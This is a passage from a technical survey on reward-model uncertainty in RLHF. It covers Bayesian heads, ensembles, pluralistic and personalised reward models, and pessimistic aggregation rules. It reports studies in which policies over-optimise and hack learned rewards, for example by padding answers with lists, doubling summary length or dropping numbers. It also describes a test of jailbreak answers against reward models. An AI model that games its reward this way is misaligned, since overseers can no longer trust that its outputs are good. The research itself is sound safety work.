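A developer can calculate which weights are plausible for a single head instead of training several heads. The Bayesian linear head computes the reward as the dot product of its weights $\theta$ and the frozen model's representation $z$ of an answer. The developer starts with a normal prior over the weights and updates it with the preference data.

The exact updated distribution is hard to compute, so developers use the Laplace approximation. They find the best-fitting weights and centre a normal distribution on them, with a width set by the curvature of the loss at that point. Where the loss rises steeply, small changes to the weights would fit the data much worse, so the distribution is narrow. The curvature matrix and the resulting uncertainty about an answer's reward are

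$$H=\sum w\,(z_c-z_r)(z_c-z_r)^\top+\lambda I,\qquad u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},$$

where the sum covers the training pairs, $z_c$ and $z_r$ represent the chosen and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior.

For example, suppose the representation has two features, politeness and the use of tables. In each of 100 training pairs, the answers differ by 1 in politeness and by 0 in the use of tables. With $w=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty about an answer with one unit of politeness and no tables is $1/\sqrt{101}\approx 0.10$. For an answer with one unit of tables and no politeness, it is 1. Another 300 such pairs would halve the 0.10 but leave the 1 unchanged, because none of the pairs compares an answer that uses tables with one that doesn't.

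In the full formula, $w$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. $w$ is 0.25 when the predicted split is even and 0.09 when it is 90–10, so pairs with a near-even predicted split reduce the uncertainty more than pairs with a lopsided one. *RewardUQ* sets every $w$ to 1 so that updates take less computation. $H$ then doesn't depend on the votes, so the uncertainty is the same whether annotators were unanimous or evenly split.

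### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* compares small heads, adapters, dropout and the Bayesian head on RewardBench, after training on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. Some models started as ordinary Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others as Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers tested adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more compute.

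Each method puts an interval around each answer's score, and a ranking of two answers counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs that a model ranks confidently and correctly, and the confident-false rate is the share it ranks confidently but wrongly. If a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 50 of them confidently, and is confident about 5 of its 20 mistakes, the rates are 50% and 5%.

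Requiring the two intervals not to overlap ignores whether the ensemble's members agree on the gap between the scores. With intervals of two standard deviations either side of the mean, the three members above put A between 0 and 4 and B between −1 and 3. The intervals overlap, so the judgement counts as unconfident, although every member ranks A higher by the same amount. Measuring the spread of the gap, instead of the spread of each score, would avoid this.

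The researchers combine the confident-true rate $CT$, the confident-false rate $CF$ and the accuracy $a$ into a ranking score:

$$\frac{CT}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{CF}{(1-a)+0.2a}.$$

The model in the example would score 0.46. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the small heads beat it on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The small heads and the Bayesian head, which can't change the underlying language model, did much better when they started from Skywork than from ordinary Qwen3, where they fell behind the adapters and dropout. Skywork models had higher accuracy and higher confident-true rates. Larger models generally did better, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They conclude that model size and initialisation have the largest effect, and that most earlier work could have benefited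 from other design choices, especially a better starting model.

This conclusion depends partly on the ranking score, which rewards accuracy as well as useful intervals. A model that is right 90% of the time but gives every score an uninformative, zero-width interval would get 0.62, more than the example model. The Skywork models were also trained on about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains, so their advantage comes largely from data.

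*RewardUQ* also tests the calibration of the bounds. The lower bound on the probability that the first answer is preferred is calculated from the bottom of that answer's score interval and the top of the second answer's. Its error is how far the first answer's actual win rate falls below the bound, so if the lower bounds in a bin average 70%, a win rate of 65% gives an error of 5 percentage points and a win rate of 90% gives an error of zero. The average error was below 1 percentage point for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback and typically below 4 points overall, but it rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

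A method can get a low error just by giving wide intervals, since bounds of 0% and 100% are never wrong. A low error therefore means little unless the confident-true rate is also high. RewardBench has only one correct choice per pair, so these tests can't show whether a predicted 60% matches a 60–40 split among people. The study also didn't use any of the uncertainties to train a policy or choose data.

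### Choosing which comparisons to label

Model uncertainty shrinks with more data, so it can guide which pairs to label next. A single-score model can only be used to select pairs with predictions close to 50–50, and people simply disagree on many of those. An ensemble helps distinguish such pairs from those where the model lacks data. Another vote adds little information if every member predicts 50%, but it is strong evidence against half the members if half predict 10% and the rest predict 90%.

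Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an ensemble of ten small heads. For each prompt, the language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and the system picked two for a simulated rater to compare. After every 32 comparisons, it updated the heads. They measured progress by how often the rater preferred the reward model's choice from 100 answers to a single answer from Gemini Nano.

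The best method was double Thompson sampling. It picks a head at random and takes the answer that head scores highest, then picks more heads at random until one scores a different answer highest. The rater compares these two answers, so the labels go to answers that could plausibly be the best. An alternative, infomax, chooses the pair of answers whose predicted result varies most between heads. It did well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it also used labels on bad answers.

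Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the result of 30,000 comparisons between randomly sampled answers, and it clearly beat the best method that used a single-score model. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the ensemble predicted individual votes about as well as the single-score model but was much better at predicting two votes jointly. Suppose one head gives the longer answer a 90% chance of winning each of two comparisons, and another head gives it 10%. The average for each comparison is 50%, which a single-score model might also predict. But averaging the two heads' joint forecasts gives a 41% chance that the longer answer wins both times, whereas two independent 50% forecasts give 25%. The ensemble can therefore use the result of the first comparison to predict the second.

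The tenfold saving was measured in a simulation that suits the method. The simulated rater was a larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro, with random Bradley–Terry noise added to its choices. It gave the same label twice only about 62% of the time on average, but its disagreements were independent noise around one shared reward. Real raters with lasting differences in taste would be harder to learn from. *RewardUQ* lists several later methods for choosing comparisons by uncertainty, and its ranking score gives higher marks to confident correct judgements, partly to suit this use.

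### Reward functions that stand for groups

An ensemble trained on pooled votes loses the minority view as its members converge. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train the members to differ in the same proportions as people do. Each reward function $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

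For the three answers A, B and C in the earlier example, two functions are enough to reproduce the votes. One ranks them A, B, C with a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them C, B, A with a weight of 0.4, so every pair splits 60–40. A Bradley–Terry model can come close to these percentages with its three scores, but it provides only one ranking for training a policy. The two functions can be used to train two policies, one for each group. They still can't show that everyone likes B nearly as much as their own favourite, because pairwise calibration depends only on the order of the scores, not the distances between them.

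A small set of reward functions can approximate a large population. Suppose we could pick $k$ people at random and weight their reward functions equally. If the population splits evenly over a pair of responses, the expected squared error in the predicted split would be $0.25/k$. With 25 functions, that would be 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points, regardless of the population's size. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

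A calibrated set might include functions that encode extreme views. Another theorem shows that developers can remove these if they accept somewhat worse calibration, but the guarantee is loose. Starting from a squared error of 0.01, one choice of settings removes only functions that disagree with a random annotator on more than 60% of pairs, and allows the typical error to grow from 10 to 35 percentage points.

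In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one function at a time. The first learns from soft labels. Each later function learns from the residual, which is the actual share of votes minus the share that the current set predicts, and they then recalculate all the weights. For example, if 70% of people prefer the first answer and the first function ranks it higher, the set predicts 100% and the residual is −0.3. This trains the second function to rank the other answer higher, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would match the votes.

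The experiment used sets of eight reward functions, trained from Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries. Two to four functions were enough to get a lower error than any single function that always sides with the majority could reach, and the gains levelled off at about six. This baseline is weak because, on a pair of responses that splits annotators 60–40, a function that always sides with the majority has a squared error of 0.16, while a Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 0.405 between the two scores has none. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the set predicts votes better than a single-score model trained on soft labels.

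The functions in each set also ranked new answers differently, which Halpern and colleagues take as evidence that they capture distinct preferences. But training on residuals would produce differences even if they didn't. When everyone prefers one answer and the first function already ranks it higher, the residual is zero, so the loss doesn't train the next function to rank it higher too.

The sarcastic and emoji replies also illustrate a deeper limit. If we add a plain reply that everyone rates 3, two different populations can produce the same votes. In the first, half of readers love both the sarcastic and emoji replies and rank the plain one last, while the other half dislike both and rank it first. We can assume that each half splits evenly between sarcasm and emoji. In the second, half of readers rank sarcasm first, plain second and emoji last, and the other half rank them in reverse.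 Every pair of replies splits 50–50 in both populations. A set of reward functions can represent either one, but we can't tell from anonymous votes which is real, or even whether half of readers like the plain reply best or nobody does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to find some set that matches the votes, not to recover the true groups.

### Inferring a reward function for each person

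The missing information is available if the dataset records which votes came from the same person. In the first population, anyone who prefers sarcasm to the plain reply also prefers emoji to it, while in the second, nobody prefers both. Two votes per reader would therefore be enough to tell the populations apart.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, in which an encoder takes several comparisons made by the same person and outputs a normal distribution over a list of numbers $z$ that describes that person's taste. The reward model then scores an answer using both the text and a sample of $z$, so each value of $z$ gives a complete reward function. Training maximises the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's choices, minus a penalty for moving the distribution of $z$ away from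 a standard normal distribution.

This design can separate disagreement between users from the model's uncertainty. As a new user answers more questions, the distribution of $z$ for that user should narrow, but the differences in $z$ between users remain. Poddar and colleagues also try to choose the questions whose answers would reveal most about $z$. In simulated robot tasks, this reached the same performance with half as many questions.

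The language-model experiments with VPL used artificial users built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers on several qualities. One user always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. With GPT-2 as the base model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a Bradley–Terry model and 49.6% for a distributional model of the kind that Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced. With four users, the figures were 61.5%, 53.5% and 52.9%. The gap with two users is large because the researchers removed the pairs on which both users agreed, so a model without information about who is choosing can hardly do better than chance. The results show that a few choices from the same user can identify which of two simple rules that user follows, but real people are less consistent and agree on many pairs.

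The reward model can also learn to ignore $z$, which turns it back into a single-score model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL did this on users built from UltraFeedback, whose values of $z$ merged into one cluster. They suggest that a strong reward model can fit the votes well enough from the text alone, and that noisy votes make $z$ hard to learn. Even on a toy dataset about favourite pets, VPL failed this way with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but not with a 3-billion-parameter one.

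To detect collapse in VPL, Kim and Kim reverse all of a user's choices and run the encoder again. If the encoder's output $z$ hardly changes, it contains nothing about the user's taste. When VPL worked, the mean of $z$ changed sign and its variance stayed the same. Kim and Kim therefore add a loss that encourages this pattern, change the encoder and the reward model, and report less collapse and better predictions.

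*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also infers a hidden variable, a set of weights for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, but from the prompt alone. Two users who ask the same question therefore get the same distribution of weights, even if one loves sarcasm and the other hates it.

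## Turning a reward distribution into a training signal or a decision

Policy training needs one number per answer and best-of-N needs a ranking, so a developer with a distributional reward model has to reduce each distribution to a number. Drawing a random score from the distribution at every training step is in effect a choice to use the mean, because ordinary policy-gradient methods average over many steps and the random scores push the policy in the same direction, on average, as the mean would.

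The mean doesn't reflect the spread of the scores. Most alternatives are pessimistic, meaning they usually score an uncertain answer below its mean. Suppose ten reward models score two answers. Eight give the first answer 2 and two give it −2, perhaps because those two have learned to penalise a trick that the others reward. All ten give the second answer 1. The first answer's scores have a variance of 2.56 and a standard deviation of 1.6.

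| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1 |
| 25% quantile | 2 | 1 |
| 10% quantile | −2 | 1 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.4 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.08 | 1 |
| Worst member | −2 | 1 |

A quantile depends heavily on its level. Two of the ten members give the first answer a score of −2 and the other eight give it 2, so any level below 20% gives −2 and any level above it gives 2. The worst member's score depends on the size of the ensemble, because adding members can lower the minimum but never raise it.

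### A formula that contains the other rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the variance penalty and the worst member from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the reward distribution $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make an answer look bad, but who pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The answer's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

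$$\tilde r=\min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

To see why the two sides are equal, write $Z$ for $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and let $Q^*$ be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each score by $e^{-r/\beta}/Z$. Substituting $Q^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log Z.$$

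A KL divergence is never negative, and this one is zero when $Q=Q^*$, so the minimum is $-\beta\log Z$. Risk theorists call this minimum the entropic risk measure.

For the ten reward models at $\beta=4$, the adversary raises the probability of −2 from 20% to about 40%, which lowers the average score from 1.2 to 0.38. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.44 for this change gives an effective reward of 0.82.

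The other rules follow from the size of $\beta$ and the shape of the distribution:

- When $\beta$ is very large, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1-r/\beta$. The logarithm of its average is then close to $-\mu/\beta$, where $\mu$ is the mean, so the effective reward approaches $\mu$.
- When $\beta$ is close to zero, the lowest score dominates the average. With $K$ ensemble members, the effective reward lies between the lowest score and that score plus $\beta\log K$, so it approaches the worst member's score.
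- For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is exactly $e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$. The effective reward is therefore $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The ten scores in the example don't follow a normal distribution, so the variance penalty only approximates the exact formula:

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
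|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At $\beta=0.25$, the variance penalty pushes the answer's score below every member's score, a result that no reweighting of those scores could produce. At $\beta=1$, the penalized score is too high, because the two low scores are much further from the mean than the eight high ones, and the variance is the same whichever side of the mean the outliers are on.

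Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula depends on finer details of the distribution's shape that are hard to estimate from a few members. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five members, by their calculation. They compute the variance by dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$, which would raise the 2.56 in the example to 2.84.

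The same mathematics can make uncertainty raise a reward. If a developer treats the reward as unknown and takes the standard Bayesian average over it, the effective reward is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is 1.46 in the example at $\beta=4$. In the trained policy, a reward of $r$ multiplies an answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. Eight of the members would multiply the first answer's probability by 1.65, and two would multiply it by 0.61. This optimistic formula uses the ordinary average of these factors (1.44), the mean reward uses their geometric mean (1.35), and the pessimistic formula uses their harmonic mean (1.23). The derivation gives no reason to prefer any of the three. The reason to choose the pessimistic one is to limit reward hacking, because training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

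### The variance penalty depends on the units

Comparisons between answers don't fix the scale of a Gaussian reward model, but the ranking under a variance penalty can depend on that scale. Suppose one answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At $\beta=1$, the penalised rewards are $1-0.5=0.5$ and $0.6-0.02=0.58$, so the second answer ranks first. If we halve both means and both standard deviations, the first answer still wins 65% of comparisons, as it did before. But the penalised rewards become $0.5-0.125=0.375$ and $0.3-0.005=0.295$, so the first answer now ranks first.

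The order reverses because halving the scores halves the means but divides the variances by four. Two reward models that fit the votes equally well, or two training runs of one model, can therefore select different answers to show. Halving $\beta$ along with the scores would restore the original order, but a developer who has only comparisons doesn't know which scale is right.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem, because means and standard deviations scale together. In the example, subtracting one standard deviation ranks the second answer first on either scale. A lower quantile of a normal distribution has the same advantage, because it equals the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations. Policy training still depends on scale under either rule, since halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty.

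### Lower quantiles against jailbreaks

A jailbreak prompt is meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues suspected that training reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels contributes to the problem. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt is often more helpful than a refusal, and in a single score the helpfulness can offset the harm. A distributional model trained on the same mixture could give the harmful answer a high mean and a wide spread, because the two kinds of label conflict. Ranking answers by a low quantile would then place the refusal above the harmful answer.

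To test this, they took an existing collection of ChatGPT's and Claude's answers to jailbreak prompts and kept the 187 pairs in which one chatbot had given a safe answer and the other a harmful one. They scored each pair with several reward models, and ranked the distributional models' outputs both by the mean and by the 1% quantile, which for a normal distribution is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. They also measured how often each model picked the answer that annotators had found more helpful on ordinary prompts.

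| Reward model | Harmful answer ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten categories, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten categories, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

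Using the low quantile helped both distributional models. The ten-category model went from 60 mistaken pairs to 25 without becoming less helpful. The single-score model trained on the same mixture made 47 mistakes. The mean-and-variance model made 38 with the low quantile, but the difference of nine pairs from the single-score model could be chance.

The test suits the method because half the labels came from people or GPT-3.5 judging harmlessness alone, so the bottom of an answer's distribution mostly reflects one known objective. A developer who knows which labels concern harm can train a separate model on them and decide explicitly how to combine the two scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose the quantile for cases where nobody recorded what the annotators were judging, such as when annotators interpret the same instructions differently.

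Hahami and colleagues also didn't train a policy. The reward models scored answers that other chatbots had written, and none of those answers was optimised to have a high 1% quantile. A policy trained on that quantile could raise its reward by finding harmful answers whose predicted distributions are too narrow, and so exploit errors in the predicted spread as well as in the mean. They mention that Dorka has proposed training policies on the lower quantiles of his quantile model.

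### Ensembles and over-optimisation

The main evidence about policies trained with pessimistic rewards comes from two 2023 experiments on models that are very small by current standards. Both study over-optimisation, in which a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator and to label the preference pairs. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels, most of them with 44 million parameters. The members learned from the same data and differed only in the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators. They compared three ways of combining the members' scores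 into a reward, which were the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

All three rules beat single reward models in best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Their gold scores were higher by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70 to 75% with noisy ones. The two pessimistic rules showed no over-optimisation. The mean showed over-optimisation with noisy labels, because one member that badly overrates an answer can pull the average up.

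In PPO training, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, and eliminated it once the researchers added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that the final answers were noticeably worse. The variance penalty also seems to limit how far the policy moves towards answers that the members score differently. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew by only about 20% under this rule, compared with about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean.

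These experiments used values of $\lambda$ that conflict with the default proposed by Hahami and colleagues, who set $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ and, for simplicity, use the strength of the KL penalty as $\beta$. A KL penalty of 0.01 would then require $\lambda=50$, but Coste and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ in the training runs where they tracked the variance. With $\lambda=50$, the first answer in the ten-member example would get a reward of about −127. The exact formula would give −1.98, which is almost the worst member's score. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ and the KL penalty's strength play different roles and needn't be equal, and that a freely chosen $\lambda$ may be making up for poorly calibrated variances. But without the link between the two strengths, a developer can't use the formula to decide how pessimistic to be and has to tune $\lambda$ again. Hahami and colleagues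 didn't train any policies to test the default.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human labels. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and made five reward models from each, to compare ensembles whose members came from different pretrained models with ensembles whose members came from the same one. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering requests helpfully, and writing summaries faithful to a news article.

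The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data but disagreed on new answers. Two models with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. Averaging the scores of five models therefore helped. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the best-of-N choice above an ordinary answer 85.3% of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter model made the choice. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining.

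Pessimistic rules added little to this. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the lowest score from any member was generally worse, though the pessimistic rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

Taking the worst member's score also requires the members' scores to be comparable. If one member's scores for a prompt happen to be 10 points below the others', the ensemble ranks the answers as that member would alone. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with the same kind of penalty on each pair's scores that *RewardUQ* uses.

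The more serious problem was that the ensemble's members shared some errors. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data contained a list, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length, while summaries from policies trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes mistakes less likely. No aggregation rule can correct an error that every member makes. If all ten members give a pointless list a score of 2, the mean, the minimum and every quantile are 2, and the variance is zero.

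Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. Policy training moves the answers into that region. Shared errors probably also explain much of the difference between the two studies. Random label flips vary from pair to pair, so they don't give the members a shared bias, but human raters may consistently favour some superficial feature, which every member then learns.

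The amount of reward hacking detected also depends on the evaluator. In policy training, PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model, which was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the preferences and measure quality, so their evaluation could not detect errors that the ensembles inherited from that model.

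Later work tried to reduce the overhead of ensembles. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that even ensembles of adapters add memory and computation, and looks for an uncertainty estimate that works with a single trained reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that one comparison found ensembles of adapters more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. It also describes an approach that averages the members' weights into a single model. This model runs as fast as any other single model, but it returns only one score, so a developer can no longer see where the members disagreed.

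### Discounting uncertain rewards

The ensemble rules above subtract something from the reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides it instead. If $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation across an ensemble and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation across annotators, the discounted value of an action with mean value $\mu$ is

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(a\,\sigma_m+b\,\sigma_h)},$$

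where $a$ and $b$ set the weight of each kind of uncertainty. An action with a mean of 2 gets a value of 1 if the uncertainty term in the denominator is 1.

Dividing the mean reward by a term that grows with uncertainty penalizes uncertainty only when the mean is positive. If the divisor is 2, a mean of −2 becomes −1, so uncertainty raises the value of a bad action. The paper's proofs that uncertainty lowers the value assume a positive mean. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so applying this rule to them could lower or raise the value of uncertain actions, depending on an arbitrary constant added to all the scores.

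The experiments don't involve language models. In the main one, an agent moves around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, and some squares are traps that give a reward although visiting them is bad for the true objective. Three simulated annotators rate the agent's actions. One is stable, one mildly favours the traps, and one rates the traps erratically. On the largest grid, discounting cut visits to traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 for a standard agent to 274. The agent's average reward was 1.23, against 165.87 for the standard agent. Singha explains that the low figure is intentional, since avoiding the traps means giving up their rewards. But 1.23 is well below the 10 points for reaching the goal, so the agent may often have failed to get there.

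A smaller test measured the effect of each kind of uncertainty separately. The standard agent visited traps 16.2 times on average, and estimating uncertainty without discounting the reward only reduced this to 13.5. Discounting the reward for the annotators' disagreement alone reduced the visits to 9, and for the ensemble's disagreement alone to 4. Discounting for both nearly eliminated them.

Singha programmed the annotators to disagree about the traps. If the erratic annotator had rated the goal erratically instead, the same rule would have discounted the goal. The test therefore can't show whether disagreement among real people is a sign of a bad answer.

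### Whether to penalise disagreement

Pessimism is easiest to justify for model uncertainty. Best-of-N and policy training select answers with overestimated rewards, and a wide spread across an ensemble suggests that an overestimate is likely. Disagreement between people doesn't create overestimates in the same way. If 10,000 readers have rated a joke, we know its average rating almost exactly, even if the ratings vary widely. Lowering the joke's reward because it is divisive changes how much each reader's opinion counts rather than correcting an error.

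Subtracting a variance penalty from the mean score is likely to make a policy's replies bland. Suppose 60% of readers give a sarcastic reply 5 and 40% give it 1, while everyone gives a plain reply 3. The sarcastic reply has the higher mean, 3.4, and most readers prefer it. But its variance is 3.84, so subtracting half the variance reduces its reward to 1.48, while the plain reply keeps its reward of 3. A policy trained on that reward would learn to write the plain reply. Humour and firm opinions divide readers on many prompts, so the policy would probably learn to avoid them in general.

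A penalty can also override the interests of a minority. In the college-admissions chatbot example, suppose that information about the Pell Grant is worth −0.1 to the 80% of students who don't need it and 2 to the 20% who do, and that leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Including it has a mean value of 0.32. Its variance is 0.71, nearly all of it due to how much the poorer students gain, and subtracting half of that from the mean gives −0.03. The worst case and the 1% quantile are both −0.1. All three rules would therefore leave the information out, at the expense of the students who need it, even though the spread should have drawn attention to them. The exact entropic formula at $\beta=1$ gives 0.09 and keeps the information, because it penalises low values much more than spread caused by high ones.

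In other cases, pessimism protects a minority. If a joke is worth 1 to 90% of readers and −5 to the 10% it insults, its mean is 0.4, which beats saying nothing. The entropic formula at $\beta=1$ gives −2.72, and the other pessimistic rules also reject the joke, except for a quantile rule set above 10%. When these rules are applied to disagreement, they are ethical positions about how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. The worst-case rule gives every person a veto, while the 1% quantile gives one to any group that makes up more than 1% of the annotators and ignores smaller groups, however badly an answer affects them. The 1% quantile also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate, since a few who rate everything they dislike as low as possible could decide the outcome.

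Pessimism can be defended on safety grounds, because a developer may want a veto over harmful responses. One of the jailbreak prompts asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Taking the mean lets the article's usefulness to the person asking offset the danger to drivers, and many people would reject that trade. Annotators can also disagree about harm because some of them have made a mistake. If three annotators approve a set of medical instructions and the fourth notices that the dose is dangerous, the other three have missed an error, not expressed a different preference.

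This is a good reason for caution about predicted harm, but not about spread in general. In the jailbreak experiment, the low end of the distribution represented harm because the researchers had mixed in harmlessness labels. In a dataset where people disagree mostly about length or humour, scoring by the same quantile would penalise long or funny answers. A developer could instead train a separate model of harm, apply a pessimistic rule to its output, and rank the remaining answers by the mean or another rule they can justify.

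A developer can also penalise model uncertainty without penalising disagreement, by subtracting only a multiple of the variance of the ensemble members' means. This is possible because an ensemble's total variance splits into these two parts for scores just as it does for votes. Suppose the members' means for the sarcastic reply have a standard deviation of 0.1, and so a variance of 0.01. Subtracting half of that variance lowers the reply's reward from 3.4 to 3.395, which is still higher than the plain reply's. But this works only if the predicted variances describe people's opinions, and they may not when they come from comparisons alone or from another model's scores. Setting $b$ to zero in Singha's formula has a similar purpose.

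### Abstaining or asking a person

When a distribution is too wide, the system can decline to choose and pass the case to another judge instead of turning the distribution into a number. Wang and colleagues' diffusion model became more accurate when it skipped the pairs with the most uncertain predictions. Hahami and colleagues cite work that sends uncertain cases to a stronger judge model.

The right person to ask depends on the kind of uncertainty. If we treat the share of the ten reward models that gave each score as a probability, the first of the two answers they scored has an 80% chance of being worth 2 and a 20% chance of being worth −2, and the second is worth 1. Choosing the answer with the higher mean gives an average of 1.2. An expert who could tell which models were right would let the developer use the first answer when it is good and the second when it isn't, for an average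 of $0.8\times 2+0.2\times 1=1.8$. The expert's check is worth up to 0.6 points, which the developer can compare with its cost.

Disagreement about the sarcastic reply is a matter of taste, so the person to ask is the user rather than an expert, another annotator or a stronger judge model. If users say whether they like sarcasm, the 60% who like it can get the sarcastic reply, which they rate 5, and the rest can get the plain one, which they rate 3. The average rating is then 4.2, which is 0.8 higher than if everyone got the sarcastic reply.

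During policy training there is usually no user to ask. The developer can leave answers with uncertain rewards out of the update or send them to annotators. Giving them all a fixed reward can bias the policy. If they all get 0 and the policy's other answers to a prompt score below 0, the policy will learn to write answers with uncertain rewards. But if the developer leaves out every answer people disagree about, the policy gets no training on the subjects where people's preferences differ most.

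## Fitting reward models by supervised learning

In supervised learning, each training example has a fixed target, and the gradient of the loss shows how to change each weight to bring the model's output closer to that target. A reward for a correct verdict gives less direct guidance, because it doesn't show which words in a judge's reasoning should have been different.

Models with a scoring layer are usually trained on preference labels, which the Bradley–Terry loss uses to adjust the gap between two scores. Judge models produce text, so their training targets are text.

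### Reading a score from a verdict

To train a judge that gives its verdict immediately, developers put the prompt and both answers into one text, $s$, that asks which answer is better. They then train the judge to continue the text with the right letter, A or B. If $v$ is that letter, the loss, as given in *RRC*, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi(v\mid s).$$

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to check one solution at a time, replying "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the solution is correct. The solution's score is the probability of "Yes". Training uses the loss language models normally learn from, but applies it to a single token (a word or piece of a word).

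*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) proposes a way to turn a judge's preference between two answers into a reward for policy training. The judge compares each new answer with a reference answer, and the reward is the score gap at which a Bradley–Terry model would predict the same preference. Suppose the judge gives "A", the new answer, a probability of 0.63 and "B", the reference answer, a probability of 0.27, with the other 0.10 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 gives a 70% chance that A is better, so the reward is $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$.

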